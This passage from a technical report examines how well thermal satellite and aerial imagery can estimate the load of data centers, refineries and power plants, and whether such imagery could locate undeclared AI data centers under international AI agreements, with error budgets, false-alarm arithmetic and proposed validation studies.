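| F-Area | Off | 0.81 °C | 0.73 °C | 0.53 °C (65%) |
| H-Area | On | 3.55 °C | 2.99 °C | 0.77 °C (22%) |
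| H-Area | Off | 1.31 °C | 1.30 °C | 0.69 °C (53%) |

At a fixed water flow, a 20 percent error in estimated cooling causes a 20 percent error in the heat estimate. The model's long-run averages were accurate in three of the four cases, so many images of a tower under steady load would give a much better estimate than one. But these tests used measured water temperatures, not temperatures from images, so a satellite estimate would have larger errors.

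The model also needed tuning. At H-Area, the new version halved the previous version's average error of 1.45 °C with the fans off, but increased the error from 0.45 to 0.77 °C with the fans on.

### Estimating power from visible plumes

Some researchers have tried to estimate power from the size of the plume above a cooling tower instead of its temperature. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* reports six field studies at a Georgia nuclear plant with two large towers, where researchers recorded visible and thermal images, temperatures inside the tower and the plant's power. A weather model simulated the plumes well when they were large and the weather was steady, but small plumes and gusty winds made the results worse.

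Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont (2024), in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels*, tested the idea on the 12-cell tower of the gas-fired plant described earlier. Eight ground cameras measured 289 plumes, ranging from about 6,000 to 1.5 million cubic metres. A physical model estimated the power from each plume's volume and the weather. Its error was under 5 percent when averaged over more than 50 cases but as much as 118 percent for single estimates, and the model explained only 36 percent of the variation between cases.

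A neural network raised that figure to more than 95 percent. The researchers developed it for one tower, and its inputs included plant data as well as data on the weather and the plume. An outsider studying a data center would have neither data from inside the facility nor known loads to train a network on.

### Refineries seen from orbit

SatVu has applied thermal imaging to refineries, where furnaces and other equipment can be far hotter than a cooling tower. The company's *Unlocking the operational reality of industrial assets* uses HotSat-1 images to identify active hydrogen, distillation and desulphurisation units at one refinery. SatVu says it could also trace the effects of a fire in the desulphurisation area on 16 November 2023. News outlets had reported the fire independently, which makes this better evidence than a warm image alone.

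HotSat-2's first images include two refineries. One is processing Cuba's own crude oil under sanctions. The other, in India, is the world's largest, and SatVu reports that its output is reduced. SatVu also used a night image to describe the production rate of the Gorgon gas plant in Australia.

Showing that a furnace is hot is much easier than estimating a refinery's output. If half of a refinery's identical units are cold, half its capacity is probably idle. If every unit is warm, the refinery could be running at 60 percent or 100 percent of capacity. Only a record of its actual output could then show whether SatVu had read the images correctly.

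### What carries over to data centers

The physics of cooling towers applies directly to data centers, because they use the same kind of fan-driven towers. Dry coolers should be easier to analyze because their exhaust gains no water vapor. If a dry cooler warms the air by 10 °C, a 1 °C camera error changes the heat estimate by 10 percent, compared with nearly 20 percent in the tower example. For both types, the analyst must know the airflow before estimating server load from the temperature.

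Analysts can also use these methods to judge whether a data center is on or off, if its warm equipment covers enough pixels. Bernstein suggested about ten pixels as a rough minimum for recognising a working plant. A dry-cooled gigawatt campus with its coolers in a yard of nine Landsat pixels would come close. The example facility's fan deck would cover 245 pixels in a SatVu image, far above the minimum.

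Few data centers discharge warm water into a river, lake or sea, so they rarely produce the concentrated hot water seen at some power plants and nuclear sites. The nuclear sites with the clearest thermal signals released at least ten times as much heat as most data centers do. Landsat 5 failed to detect the centrifuge plants at Almelo and Gronau, which were closer in power to an ordinary data center of the pre-AI era.

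Analysts of nuclear sites can often check thermal readings against other evidence. Bernstein had the plant's records of which stages were running. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, note that detectors close to a reactor can confirm it is running by picking up antineutrinos, particles that nuclear reactions release. Computers emit nothing comparable, so the closest independent check for a data center is its electricity supply.

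Nuclear sites also change more slowly than data centers. A reactor needs at least several weeks to make a useful concentration of plutonium, and a diffusion plant making weapons-grade uranium takes two or three months to reach steady production. Zhang and von Hippel could therefore accept a satellite that returned every few days. A data center can change its load within minutes, so it could run at full power for most of a week and still be idle both times the satellite passed over.

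## Can heat show that a data center is running at full load?

Thermal images can usually show that a large dry-cooled data center is running, but they cannot by themselves show that it is running at full load. If the computers use half as much power and the cooler fans slow by half, the exhaust stays just as warm and the image does not change.

A clear difference in temperature is enough to tell a running site from one with its power off. Comparing one site's load on two dates is harder, because the cooling equipment must have worked the same way on both. Estimating the load in megawatts requires knowing the temperature, airflow and weather when the image was taken.

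### Why half load can look like full load

The example facility sheds 100 megawatts at full load by warming 8,300 cubic metres of air per second by 10 °C. The heat it releases depends on both the airflow and the temperature rise, ΔT, and a thermal image can at best show ΔT. At 50 megawatts, the exhaust would be 5 °C warmer than the outside air if the fans still moved 8,300 cubic metres per second, but 10 °C warmer, the same as at full load, if they ran at half speed and moved 4,150.

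Operators have good reasons to slow the fans when load drops. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so a fan at half speed uses about an eighth as much electricity. The servers also need water at a steady temperature. In the example, water leaves the coolers 10 °C warmer than the outside air. By a standard heat-exchanger calculation with constant water flow, the fans would have to run at about half speed to keep it there at half load. A control system that simply holds the water temperature steady would therefore hide the drop in load from a thermal camera.

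The temperature of a cooling tower's exhaust can also be a misleading guide to its load. ASHRAE explains that the heat a tower sheds always equals the load on it, while the tower's capability and the wet-bulb temperature set the temperature at which the heat leaves. In one cell of the H-Area tower at Savannah River, Aleman and Garrett report that the exhaust averaged 1.2 °C colder than the outside air with the fan on and 7.3 °C warmer with the fan off. Yet at equal water flow, the cell shed nearly three times as much heat with the fan on. The fan-off readings come from the autumn, when the air was colder, which explains part of the difference.

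The table shows how several of the operator's choices other than fan speed would affect the example facility's exhaust on a 30 °C afternoon with a wet-bulb temperature of 20 °C.

| Situation | Heat released | Exhaust, relative to outside air |
|---|---|---|
| Full load, fans at full speed | 100 MW | 10 °C warmer |
| Half load, fans at half speed | 50 MW | 10 °C warmer |
| Half load, fans at full speed | 50 MW | 5 °C warmer |
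| Half load, half the coolers off | 50 MW | 10 °C warmer over half the deck, no difference over the rest |
| Full load, with a quarter more coolers running as spares | 100 MW | 8 °C warmer |
| Full load, water-assisted coolers running wet | 100 MW | 2 °C warmer |
| Same computing, with chillers carrying all the heat | Up to 125 MW | Up to 12.5 °C warmer |

A reading of 10 °C could therefore mean 50 or 100 megawatts, and a reading of 2 °C could mean a nearly idle dry-cooled site or a wet-cooled one at full load. The chiller row uses ASHRAE's traditional allowance for compressor heat. With that added heat, the image would correctly show more heat, but the computers would be doing no more work. Most of these numbers would also change with the outdoor temperature, even at constant load.

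### Is the site running at all?

Switching off a whole site removes its waste heat, whatever the fans do. Before dawn, idle coolers are about 5 °C colder than the air, while running ones are clearly warmer. One sharp thermal image of a dry-cooled site taken then can be good evidence that its computers have power.

Heat is weaker evidence that the computers are busy, because AI chips draw a good deal of power even when they have nothing to compute. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI servers, describes a training job on 50,000 chips that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while the chips pause to exchange data. If all the computers in the example facility sat idle at the same one-fifth of their computing power draw, the site would still give off about 20 megawatts of heat. Its exhaust would be 2 °C warmer than the surrounding air with the fans at full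 speed, and warmer still if they slowed.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that staying within a narrow temperature range all day may be another sign of use, because a data center's chips run and need cooling constantly. This sign is somewhat useful, since a dark roof's temperature can change by more than 50 °C between dawn and early afternoon. But a lake's temperature is also steady, and a running dry cooler's might not be, because its exhaust warms and cools with the outside air. The cooler's temperature relative to the air would be a better measure, although it also changes with fan speed.

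Even this simple use of heat would improve on some current practice. *Google Omaha*, an entry in Epoch AI's database of AI data centers, lists the campus's first building as operational from 8 April 2024 because its roof had been complete for six months and the infrastructure around it had looked complete for five. It estimates that the third building started on 30 June 2026 because little construction remained in mid-May. Both dates are reasonable guesses based on construction progress rather than heat or electricity. A thermal image taken on a cold night, when working cooling towers should stand out, could test them.

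### Evidence that narrows the answer

If an operator switches coolers off as load falls, the number of warm coolers follows the load. If 30 of the example facility's 48 coolers were warm, they would shed at most about 62 megawatts of heat at their catalogue rating of 2.08 megawatts each. Hotter water or colder air would raise that limit, so the analyst still needs some idea of the water temperature.

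Many operators will not switch coolers off, however. Running all the coolers at half speed uses an eighth of full fan power, while running half of them at full speed uses half. An efficient site will therefore keep every cooler warm, including the spares, at any load above a low minimum.

The Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images cannot show how fast a data center's fans are turning. A microphone at the fence could in principle pick up the speed from the fans' hum, although hundreds of fans at different speeds would blur the tone. A fan with seven blades that turns 12 times a second hums at 84 hertz, and slowing it to half speed halves that frequency.

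**Transformers.** These give a separate measure of the electricity entering the site. The heat a transformer loses is:

P_loss = P₀ + P_k · (S / S_r)²

P₀ is the loss in the iron core, which occurs whenever the transformer is connected. P_k is the loss in the windings at rated load, and S / S_r is the actual load as a fraction of the rating.

The example facility's transformers lose about 0.5 megawatts at full load. If the core accounts for 0.1 megawatts of that and the windings for 0.4, the transformers would lose 0.1 + 0.4 × ¼, or 0.2 megawatts, at half load. The difference in temperature between an oil-filled tank and the surrounding air is proportional to roughly the 0.8 power of the heat the tank loses, so a tank 40 °C warmer than the air at full load would be only about 19 °C warmer at half load. A thermal camera that resolved the tank could easily detect this change, and slowing the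 cooler fans would not conceal it.

Transformer temperature is also an ambiguous sign of load. Large transformers often have cooling fans that switch on as they warm up. Many sites also install twice as many transformers as they need and share the load between them, so each is only half loaded when the site is full. At such a site, the 19 °C reading could mean full load. An analyst who knew the number and ratings of the transformers could allow for this, and could watch for changes even without that information. The oil takes hours to warm or cool, so the tank's temperature reflects the average load over much of a night. The Federation of American Scientists has suggested substation heat as a topic for future thermal research.

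**Generators and the grid connection.** Hot exhaust stacks show how many turbines are running, and the turbines' combined rating limits how much power they can supply. Utilities sometimes publish the limit on grid power. In May 2025 the Memphis utility said that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts at Colossus and had requested another 150, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The sum of the turbine and grid limits is the most power a site can draw.

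*Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sudden drop in the power a data center draws from the grid can mean either that its computers are doing less work or that the site has switched to backup power. In the paper's simplified steady-state model, the voltage and current at the grid connection can be identical in both cases. A thermal image could distinguish the two, since a site on backup power would have warm coolers and hot generators, but only if a camera was overhead at the time.

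### Estimating capacity by counting fans

Epoch AI estimates a data center's power from ordinary visible-light images of its cooling equipment. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the researchers used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate capacity to the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

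Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power of the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. Peak PUE is the ratio of the facility's total power capacity to its IT power capacity. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

In a close-up of one building at Google's Omaha data center, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. At the industry-standard 3 gallons a minute per ton of cooling and 4,396 watts per ton, that flow corresponds to 211.7 megawatts, less than 1 percent above the model's figure.

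The match is impressive, but the permit gives the towers' capacity rather than the heat they actually release. The Google Omaha entry lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each completed building. Spare towers and a margin for hot days could explain some of the difference, or the seven towers may serve more than one building. Either way, an analyst who took the tower capacity for the building's load could be wrong by more than a factor of two.

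Epoch AI says true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on the operating point the designer chose. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an earlier version of the page, with the wording "depending on the chosen fan speed". Errors have been smaller where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, and the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate. The group expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be correct within a factor of 1.4. However, it tuned the model partly on those comparisons, so errors at new sites may be larger.

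The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI's model gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin when the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon data centers have no obvious fans outside, so the model does not cover them.

Capacity is a ceiling on the load. Combining it with a thermal image gives a rough formula for the load itself:

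Q = Q_cap · n · s · (ΔT / ΔT_design)

Q_cap is the capacity of the dry coolers, n is the share of units running, s is the fan speed as a share of full speed, and ΔT_design is the exhaust's temperature rise at capacity. If all the example facility's coolers are running at 60 percent speed and the exhaust is at its design value of 10 °C warmer than the air, the load is 60 megawatts. An analyst who did not know the fan speed could not rule out a load of 100 megawatts.

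### One image is one instant

Even a perfect reading of the load at 4 am on one night would not show the site's load for the rest of the week. How much this matters depends on how steadily AI data centers run.

Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150-megawatt Meta data center with 83,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The main goal in planning it was to fit as much computing as possible into a fixed electricity supply. They found that the cluster would do the most work with more GPUs, each limited to about 80 percent of its maximum power. A site can therefore reach its power limit while every chip runs below its maximum power.

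Servers often stay below their ratings too. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which servers training AI models peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 18 percent below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts. An analyst who defined full load as the sum of the equipment's ratings might never see a site reach it.

A large fleet's power demand can stay nearly constant over a day. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, estimated the hourly power of 155,410 GPUs belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba over 185 days. Demand averaged about 56 megawatts, including cooling, and varied by only about 6 percent within a typical day. When averaged by hour of day, it was lowest at 6 am but varied by only 3 percent, so images taken before dawn would hardly bias the result. Li calculated the power from GPU usage records, not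 meter readings. The fleet also spans 17 clusters, and a single site would probably vary more.

The fleet's demand rose 39 percent between the first and last weeks, in steps, as Alibaba added capacity. A site that was full in January could look only 72 percent full when measured against its July capacity. A rise in heat may therefore come from newly installed chips rather than heavier use of the old ones.

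Smaller systems have larger gaps in use. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses 2021 power measurements from an MIT cluster of 448 GPUs, which emptied for about a day every two to five weeks, apparently for maintenance. A single image of such a site would have a 3 to 7 percent chance of catching an empty day, and ten images on unrelated dates would have a 25 to 52 percent chance of catching at least one. One cold image among many warm ones is therefore not a sign that the site has closed.

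*Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for electricity-grid planners, describes AI training as highly variable and warns that a site can start or stop at a moment's notice. This is compatible with the steadiness of Li's fleet, because variations between many jobs average out across its 17 clusters, while one huge training job can stop all at once.

The water in the cooling loop smooths out the fastest changes in computing load before they reach the coolers. If the example facility's loop held 500 tonnes of water and its computers dropped from 100 to 20 megawatts for one second, the water would cool by only 0.04 °C. A stop of several minutes would show up in the exhaust, so a thermal image reflects roughly the last few minutes of load.

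Showing that a site usually runs at full load takes many images. Suppose an analyst wants to be 95 percent confident that a site is at full load at least 90 percent of the time, and can judge each image perfectly. If the site were at full load exactly 90 percent of the time, the chance that n independent images would all show full load would be 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at n = 29. Collecting 29 images would take about two months at three or four clear images a week. Images from the same week may all show the same training run, so the analyst would need more than 29.

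### Full power does not identify the work

Meta's cluster can run either training, which creates or improves an AI model, or inference, which uses a finished model to answer requests. Ardestani and colleagues planned its power around pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, because it is the most demanding job.

Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements showing that training clusters peaked within about 3 percent of their maximum rated power, while inference clusters left about 21 percent of theirs unused. If an analyst knew a site's rating and load to within a few percent, that gap might be a weak clue to which kind of work the site was doing. Thermal estimates are far too rough for this, and an operator could reach the same total power by filling the rest of the site with other work.

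The best sign of training is a regular rise and fall in power use, because thousands of chips compute and pause together many times a minute or faster. The cooling water smooths out these swings before the heat reaches the outside air, and equipment such as EasyRider's power supply would also smooth them at the grid connection.

### An error budget for one bank of coolers

Suppose a satellite like SatVu's images a compact bank of ten dry coolers at night. The bank covers 300 square metres and sheds 10 megawatts when its fans run at full speed and its exhaust is 10 °C warmer than the air. About 16 of the camera's 3.5-metre pixels lie entirely on the bank. The image shows a temperature rise of 10 °C.

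The camera noise below comes from Reinicke and Haslehurst's per-pixel sensitivity of 2 °C, assuming the noise is random. All the other sizes are assumptions.

| Source of error | Assumed size | Effect on estimated heat |
|---|---|---|
| Camera noise, averaged over 16 pixels | 0.5 °C | 5% |
| Camera calibration | 1 °C | 10% |
| Emissivity of the deck, uncertain by 3% | 0.75 °C | 8% |
| Deck surface not at the exhaust temperature | 1.5 °C | 15% |
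| Air temperature at the cooler intakes | 1 °C | 10% |
| Airflow at full fan speed | 10% | 10% |
| Fan speed, anywhere from 40 to 100% of full | 25% | 25% |
| **Combined, if the errors are independent** | | **about 35%** |

If the fan speed is unknown, the best guess is the middle of its range, 70 percent, which gives a heat output of 7 megawatts with a standard error of about 2.4. The bank is clearly running, but the image isn't precise enough to tell whether the output is 5 megawatts or 10. Knowing the fan speed exactly would reduce the combined error to about 25 percent.

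Averaging images from more nights would not reduce the errors in calibration, emissivity, deck temperature and rated airflow, which may be nearly the same every time and together come to about 22 percent. Imaging the site on one night when its load is known would remove most of them.

These errors also largely cancel when the analyst compares the same bank on two dates. If the fans run at a fixed speed, the remaining error in the ratio between two images is about 16 percent, so a change of about a third would be detectable. Ten images before the change and ten after would make a change of about 10 percent detectable. The comparison doesn't work with variable-speed fans unless the analyst can measure their speed.

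### How to test the method

No published study appears to have compared thermal estimates of a data center's load with metered records. The closest model for such a study is SRNL's *2004 Savannah River Cooling Tower Collection*. While helicopters took thermal images, the team logged which fans were on and measured water temperatures, exhaust speed, and the air temperature and humidity inside and around the tower.

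A similar test for data centers could use 20 dry-cooled sites whose operators agree to share at least hourly data on load, fan speeds and the number of running coolers. A high-resolution thermal camera would photograph each site before dawn on about 20 clear nights spread over a year. The operators would also have to log their generator use, because a drop at the grid meter may only mean that a site has switched to backup power.

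The researchers would calibrate the method on 12 sites and test it on the other eight. They should split the data by site, not by image, because a method fitted to one building's emissivity and fan settings could seem to work on new images of that building even if it failed elsewhere. The analysts would submit their estimates for the eight test sites before the operators released the true loads.

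Even if the method succeeded at all eight sites, the researchers could be 95 percent confident only that it would work at at least about 69 percent of similar sites. Raising the 69 percent to 90 percent would take 29 sites without a failure.

The test would need separate scores for detecting whether a site is on, detecting changes, and estimating megawatts. For megawatts, the thermal method should have to beat an estimate made without thermal data, by counting the fans, applying Epoch AI's model and assuming the site runs at a typical share of its capacity, such as the 82 percent ratio of average to peak demand in Li's fleet. If 80 percent of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4, their standard error is about 26 percent, which is better than the 35 percent in the error budget. However, fan counting gives the same estimate whether the site is on or off.

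A cooperative operator could measure the fan-speed problem directly in a night or two by holding the computers at constant power while stepping the fans from full speed to half, then holding the fans steady while changing the load. The National Laboratory of the Rockies would be a good place to start because Vercellino and colleagues already measure the power of AI jobs there ten times a second, and its computer hall has both a dry cooler and cooling towers.

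Bitcoin mines in Texas offer a natural experiment that needs less cooperation. Meier and colleagues describe mines as steady users of electricity unless prices prompt them to cut back. A mine the size of the one at Rockdale could cut its power use by hundreds of megawatts within minutes and restore it a few hours later, while its roofs stayed the same and the weather changed little. Texas set a series of records for electricity demand in the summer of 2023, while HotSat-1 was working, so SatVu's archive may already hold images of mines that had cut their power.

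Load cuts after sunset would be much better than those in the late afternoon, which would be hard to use because the sun would still be heating the roofs. Since many mines blow air straight through their halls, the results would be of little use for judging how well images can estimate the load of an AI site with separate coolers. The researchers would also need the mine's load for the hour of each image, from the miner or the grid operator, because a company's statement that it reduced power during a heatwave doesn't include the hour or the megawatts.

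## Could thermal images find an undeclared data center?

Thermal images are unlikely to find an undeclared data center on their own. They could strengthen or weaken a suspicion about a particular building, but searching a whole region for warm buildings would turn up far more hospitals, bakeries and factories than data centers.

### Why governments might need to search

Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit or pause the development of the most advanced AI. Most would do this by controlling hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Governments would declare their large data centers and accept inspectors or monitoring devices inside them. An undeclared site would escape this oversight, so the other parties would want a way to find it.

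Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, tracking newly made chips, and finding existing undeclared chips. As smaller sites start to matter, they expect finding undeclared chips to become impractical before the other two tasks. Six of the eight proposals they compare include satellite surveillance.

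A search also has to be quick. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers. In the model, a country six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. With equal computing power, deterring it from breaking the pause takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A search that averaged a year of Landsat images could easily finish too late.

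### Searching is harder than watching

Finding an undeclared data center is harder than monitoring a known site because the analyst must test every pixel in a region without knowing where or roughly when a change should appear.

Landsat's detection limit for a known site is about 0.9 °C, or twice the standard error, according to the earlier estimate. A region of 1 million square kilometres, about the size of Egypt, contains 100 million Landsat pixels. If the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone would push about 2.3 million of those pixels over the limit. Cutting the false alarms to about ten would require raising the limit to 2.3 °C. The smallest detectable dry-cooled site would then rise from 30 to about 76 megawatts if its fan deck fits in one pixel, and from 120 to about 300 megawatts if the deck is split evenly over four. These figures assume that nothing else on the ground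 changes, but builders and farmers alter thousands of pixels every year in a region that size.

Sharper cameras would instead detect many warm spots that aren't data centers. At SatVu's 3.5-metre resolution, the same region contains about 80 billion pixels, and the dry coolers of a 10-megawatt site cover about 24 of them. With random camera noise of 2 °C, more than 20,000 pixels would look at least 10 °C too warm by chance. Requiring several adjacent warm pixels would remove nearly all of these, but not real warm objects such as a supermarket's refrigeration plant.

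Most published work with satellite images confirms sites that are already listed. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) matched the addresses of known data centers to a map of more than 64 million American buildings. The researchers then checked high-resolution visible-light images to confirm that each address fell on a plausible data center. Without the addresses, they would have had to assess every building on the map.

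### What the proposals say about infrared

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding data centers because computing hardware gives off so much heat. They support the claim about heat by citing *Waste heat recoveries in data centers* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a review of ways to reuse it, for example to warm homes and offices. The review supports that claim, but its subject is recovering the heat, not detecting it from above.

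The missing step matters because little of the heat reaches a camera, especially from a site with evaporative cooling. The nuclear monitoring precedent that Wasil and colleagues cite is also weaker than it looks. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to evaluate countries' reports and plan inspections, which mostly means checking places it already knows about.

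In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart rate the feasibility of infrared satellites as high and expect the method to take less than a year to develop. The only earlier work they list on the method is the paper by Wasil and colleagues, so their rating is not based on new measurements.

Their idea of looking for a narrow daily temperature range suits cooling towers better than dry coolers. Suppose the air cools from 30 °C in the afternoon to 18 °C at night while its moisture stays the same. The wet-bulb temperature falls only from 20 to about 16 °C, so a tower under steady load would cool by about 4 degrees. A dry cooler with its fans at constant speed would cool by the full 12. But a search would require both day and night images of every candidate, and the public satellites that could supply them take images that are either too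 coarse or too irregularly timed.

In the same work, Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably find secret data centers and recommend tracking the chips themselves. They expect developers to get better at training one model across several sites, so clusters of 5,000 chips might matter. Such a cluster draws about 6 megawatts, which would warm a Landsat pixel by less than 0.2 °C. They also estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, computing that takes 10 megawatts today would take about 2.4 megawatts in three years and give off proportionally less heat. Their doubt is consistent with their "high" feasibility rating for infrared satellites only if the rating means that governments could soon start using the satellites, not that the satellites would find most of the sites.

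Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They list satellite and aerial images, including infrared, among 15 supplementary mechanisms, and say the images would help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. They cite no thermal measurements either, but their claim best fits the evidence because it requires only that an image help inspectors decide where to go.

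### Where the 10-megawatt figure comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centers above about 10 megawatts, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Ten megawatts is roughly the power needed for 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, which researchers often use as a unit of computing power.

The 10-megawatt figure depends on a single test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are very little evidence about small sites, because a program that found half of them would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real cut-off could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten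 acknowledge that the figure comes from one analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. They give no false-alarm rate, which matters at least as much in a search.

They attribute the cut-off to the size and shape of the cooling equipment, not its temperature. A 10-megawatt data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, with large cooling towers or chillers beside it. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of large towers next to a small building looks unusual. Smaller data centers use the same cooling equipment as neighbouring buildings.

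The table also gives the thermal signal each size would produce if the site used dry coolers of the same design as the example facility's, placed as favourably as possible.

| Site | What the cooling looks like, by Koopmanschap and Barten's account | Warming of a Landsat pixel | Area of warm coolers, in 3.5 m pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Tower arrays or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of this size | 0.3 °C | About 24 |
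| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 0.03 °C | About 2.4 |
| 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning condensers beside a 12-metre container | 0.003 °C | About a quarter |

With public satellites, heat is a worse clue than appearance. Landsat could not detect a 10-megawatt site even if the analyst knew where it was, while Clymer's program apparently could recognise one from its appearance. A camera like SatVu's might detect the coolers of a 1-megawatt site on a cold night, but it would detect a hotel's chiller just as easily, so the analyst would still have to tell the two apart.

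Some proposals would cover much smaller sites. One of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s. Those chips give off about 16 kilowatts of heat, less than many household gas boilers, and no thermal satellite could distinguish that from the other heat in a town.

All these estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site, and deliberate concealment would make detection harder at every size.

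### Most alerts would be false

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a region has 100,000 large buildings, of which 100 are data centers, and a thermal survey flags 90 percent of the data centers and 1 percent of the other buildings. These assumptions are optimistic about the survey's accuracy.

- Data centers flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Other buildings flagged: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
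- Share of flagged buildings that are data centers: 90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8 percent

Inspectors would visit about 12 buildings for every data center they found, and the survey would still miss ten data centers. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent, or one building in 1,100.

A 1 percent false-alarm rate is probably too low an estimate for a thermal survey. If 43 percent of the large buildings have cooling towers and only a tenth of those towers are running on the night of the survey, about 4,300 buildings could look like data centers. Even at 1 percent, surveying all 64 million buildings in the United States would flag about 640,000.

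Repeating the survey would remove errors caused by camera noise or a passing cloud, but a hospital's cooling plant runs every night, so it would trigger a false alarm each time.

Some of the 90 correct alerts would also be irrelevant to an agreement about AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80 percent of data-center power went to computing other than AI. AI's share has surely grown, but heat doesn't show which kind of computing a data center does. Bitcoin mines would add to the confusion. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

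### A second check on suspect sites

Written records have so far been more useful than heat for finding data centers. When researchers at Epoch AI cannot find a site in published satellite images, they use AI tools to search documents such as building permits, which often give a more precise address. They then look at visible-light images for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. There appears to be no published case of anyone discovering an unknown data center by its heat.

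According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's map covers sites that hold only about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. The map concentrates on the largest sites. Epoch AI told 404 Media that the many data centers under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

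Suppose investigators use chip sales, permits, power connections and visible-light images to narrow the 100,000 buildings to 500 suspects, 80 of which are data centers, and then order sharp night-time thermal images of all 500. The test still flags 90 percent of the data centers, but it now wrongly flags 20 percent of the other buildings, because investigators picked them for having large cooling plants or heavy power use. The images would flag 72 data centers and 84 other buildings, so 46 percent of the alerts would be correct, compared with 8 percent in the survey of the whole region. The camera would also need to cover only 500 places instead of 1 million square kilometres.

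A cold image should be given less weight than a warm one. In this example, only 8 of the 344 buildings that looked cold would be data centers, or about 2 percent. But if evaporative cooling, fog or a low load cut the detection rate from 90 to 60 percent, the number would rise to 32 of 368, or about 9 percent. Investigators could reasonably move a cold-looking building down their list, but not remove it.

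Thermal images could also help after a government has declared its sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an operator could prove its chips are idle by unplugging the data center, and that thermal imaging might help other countries confirm this. Checking a known site is much easier than searching for one, because the images only need to show whether the coolers have gone cold. SynMax's flights over the cold coolers at Vineland were close to such a test, but they could not rule out a small load. An inspector or an electricity meter would still have to confirm that the power was off.
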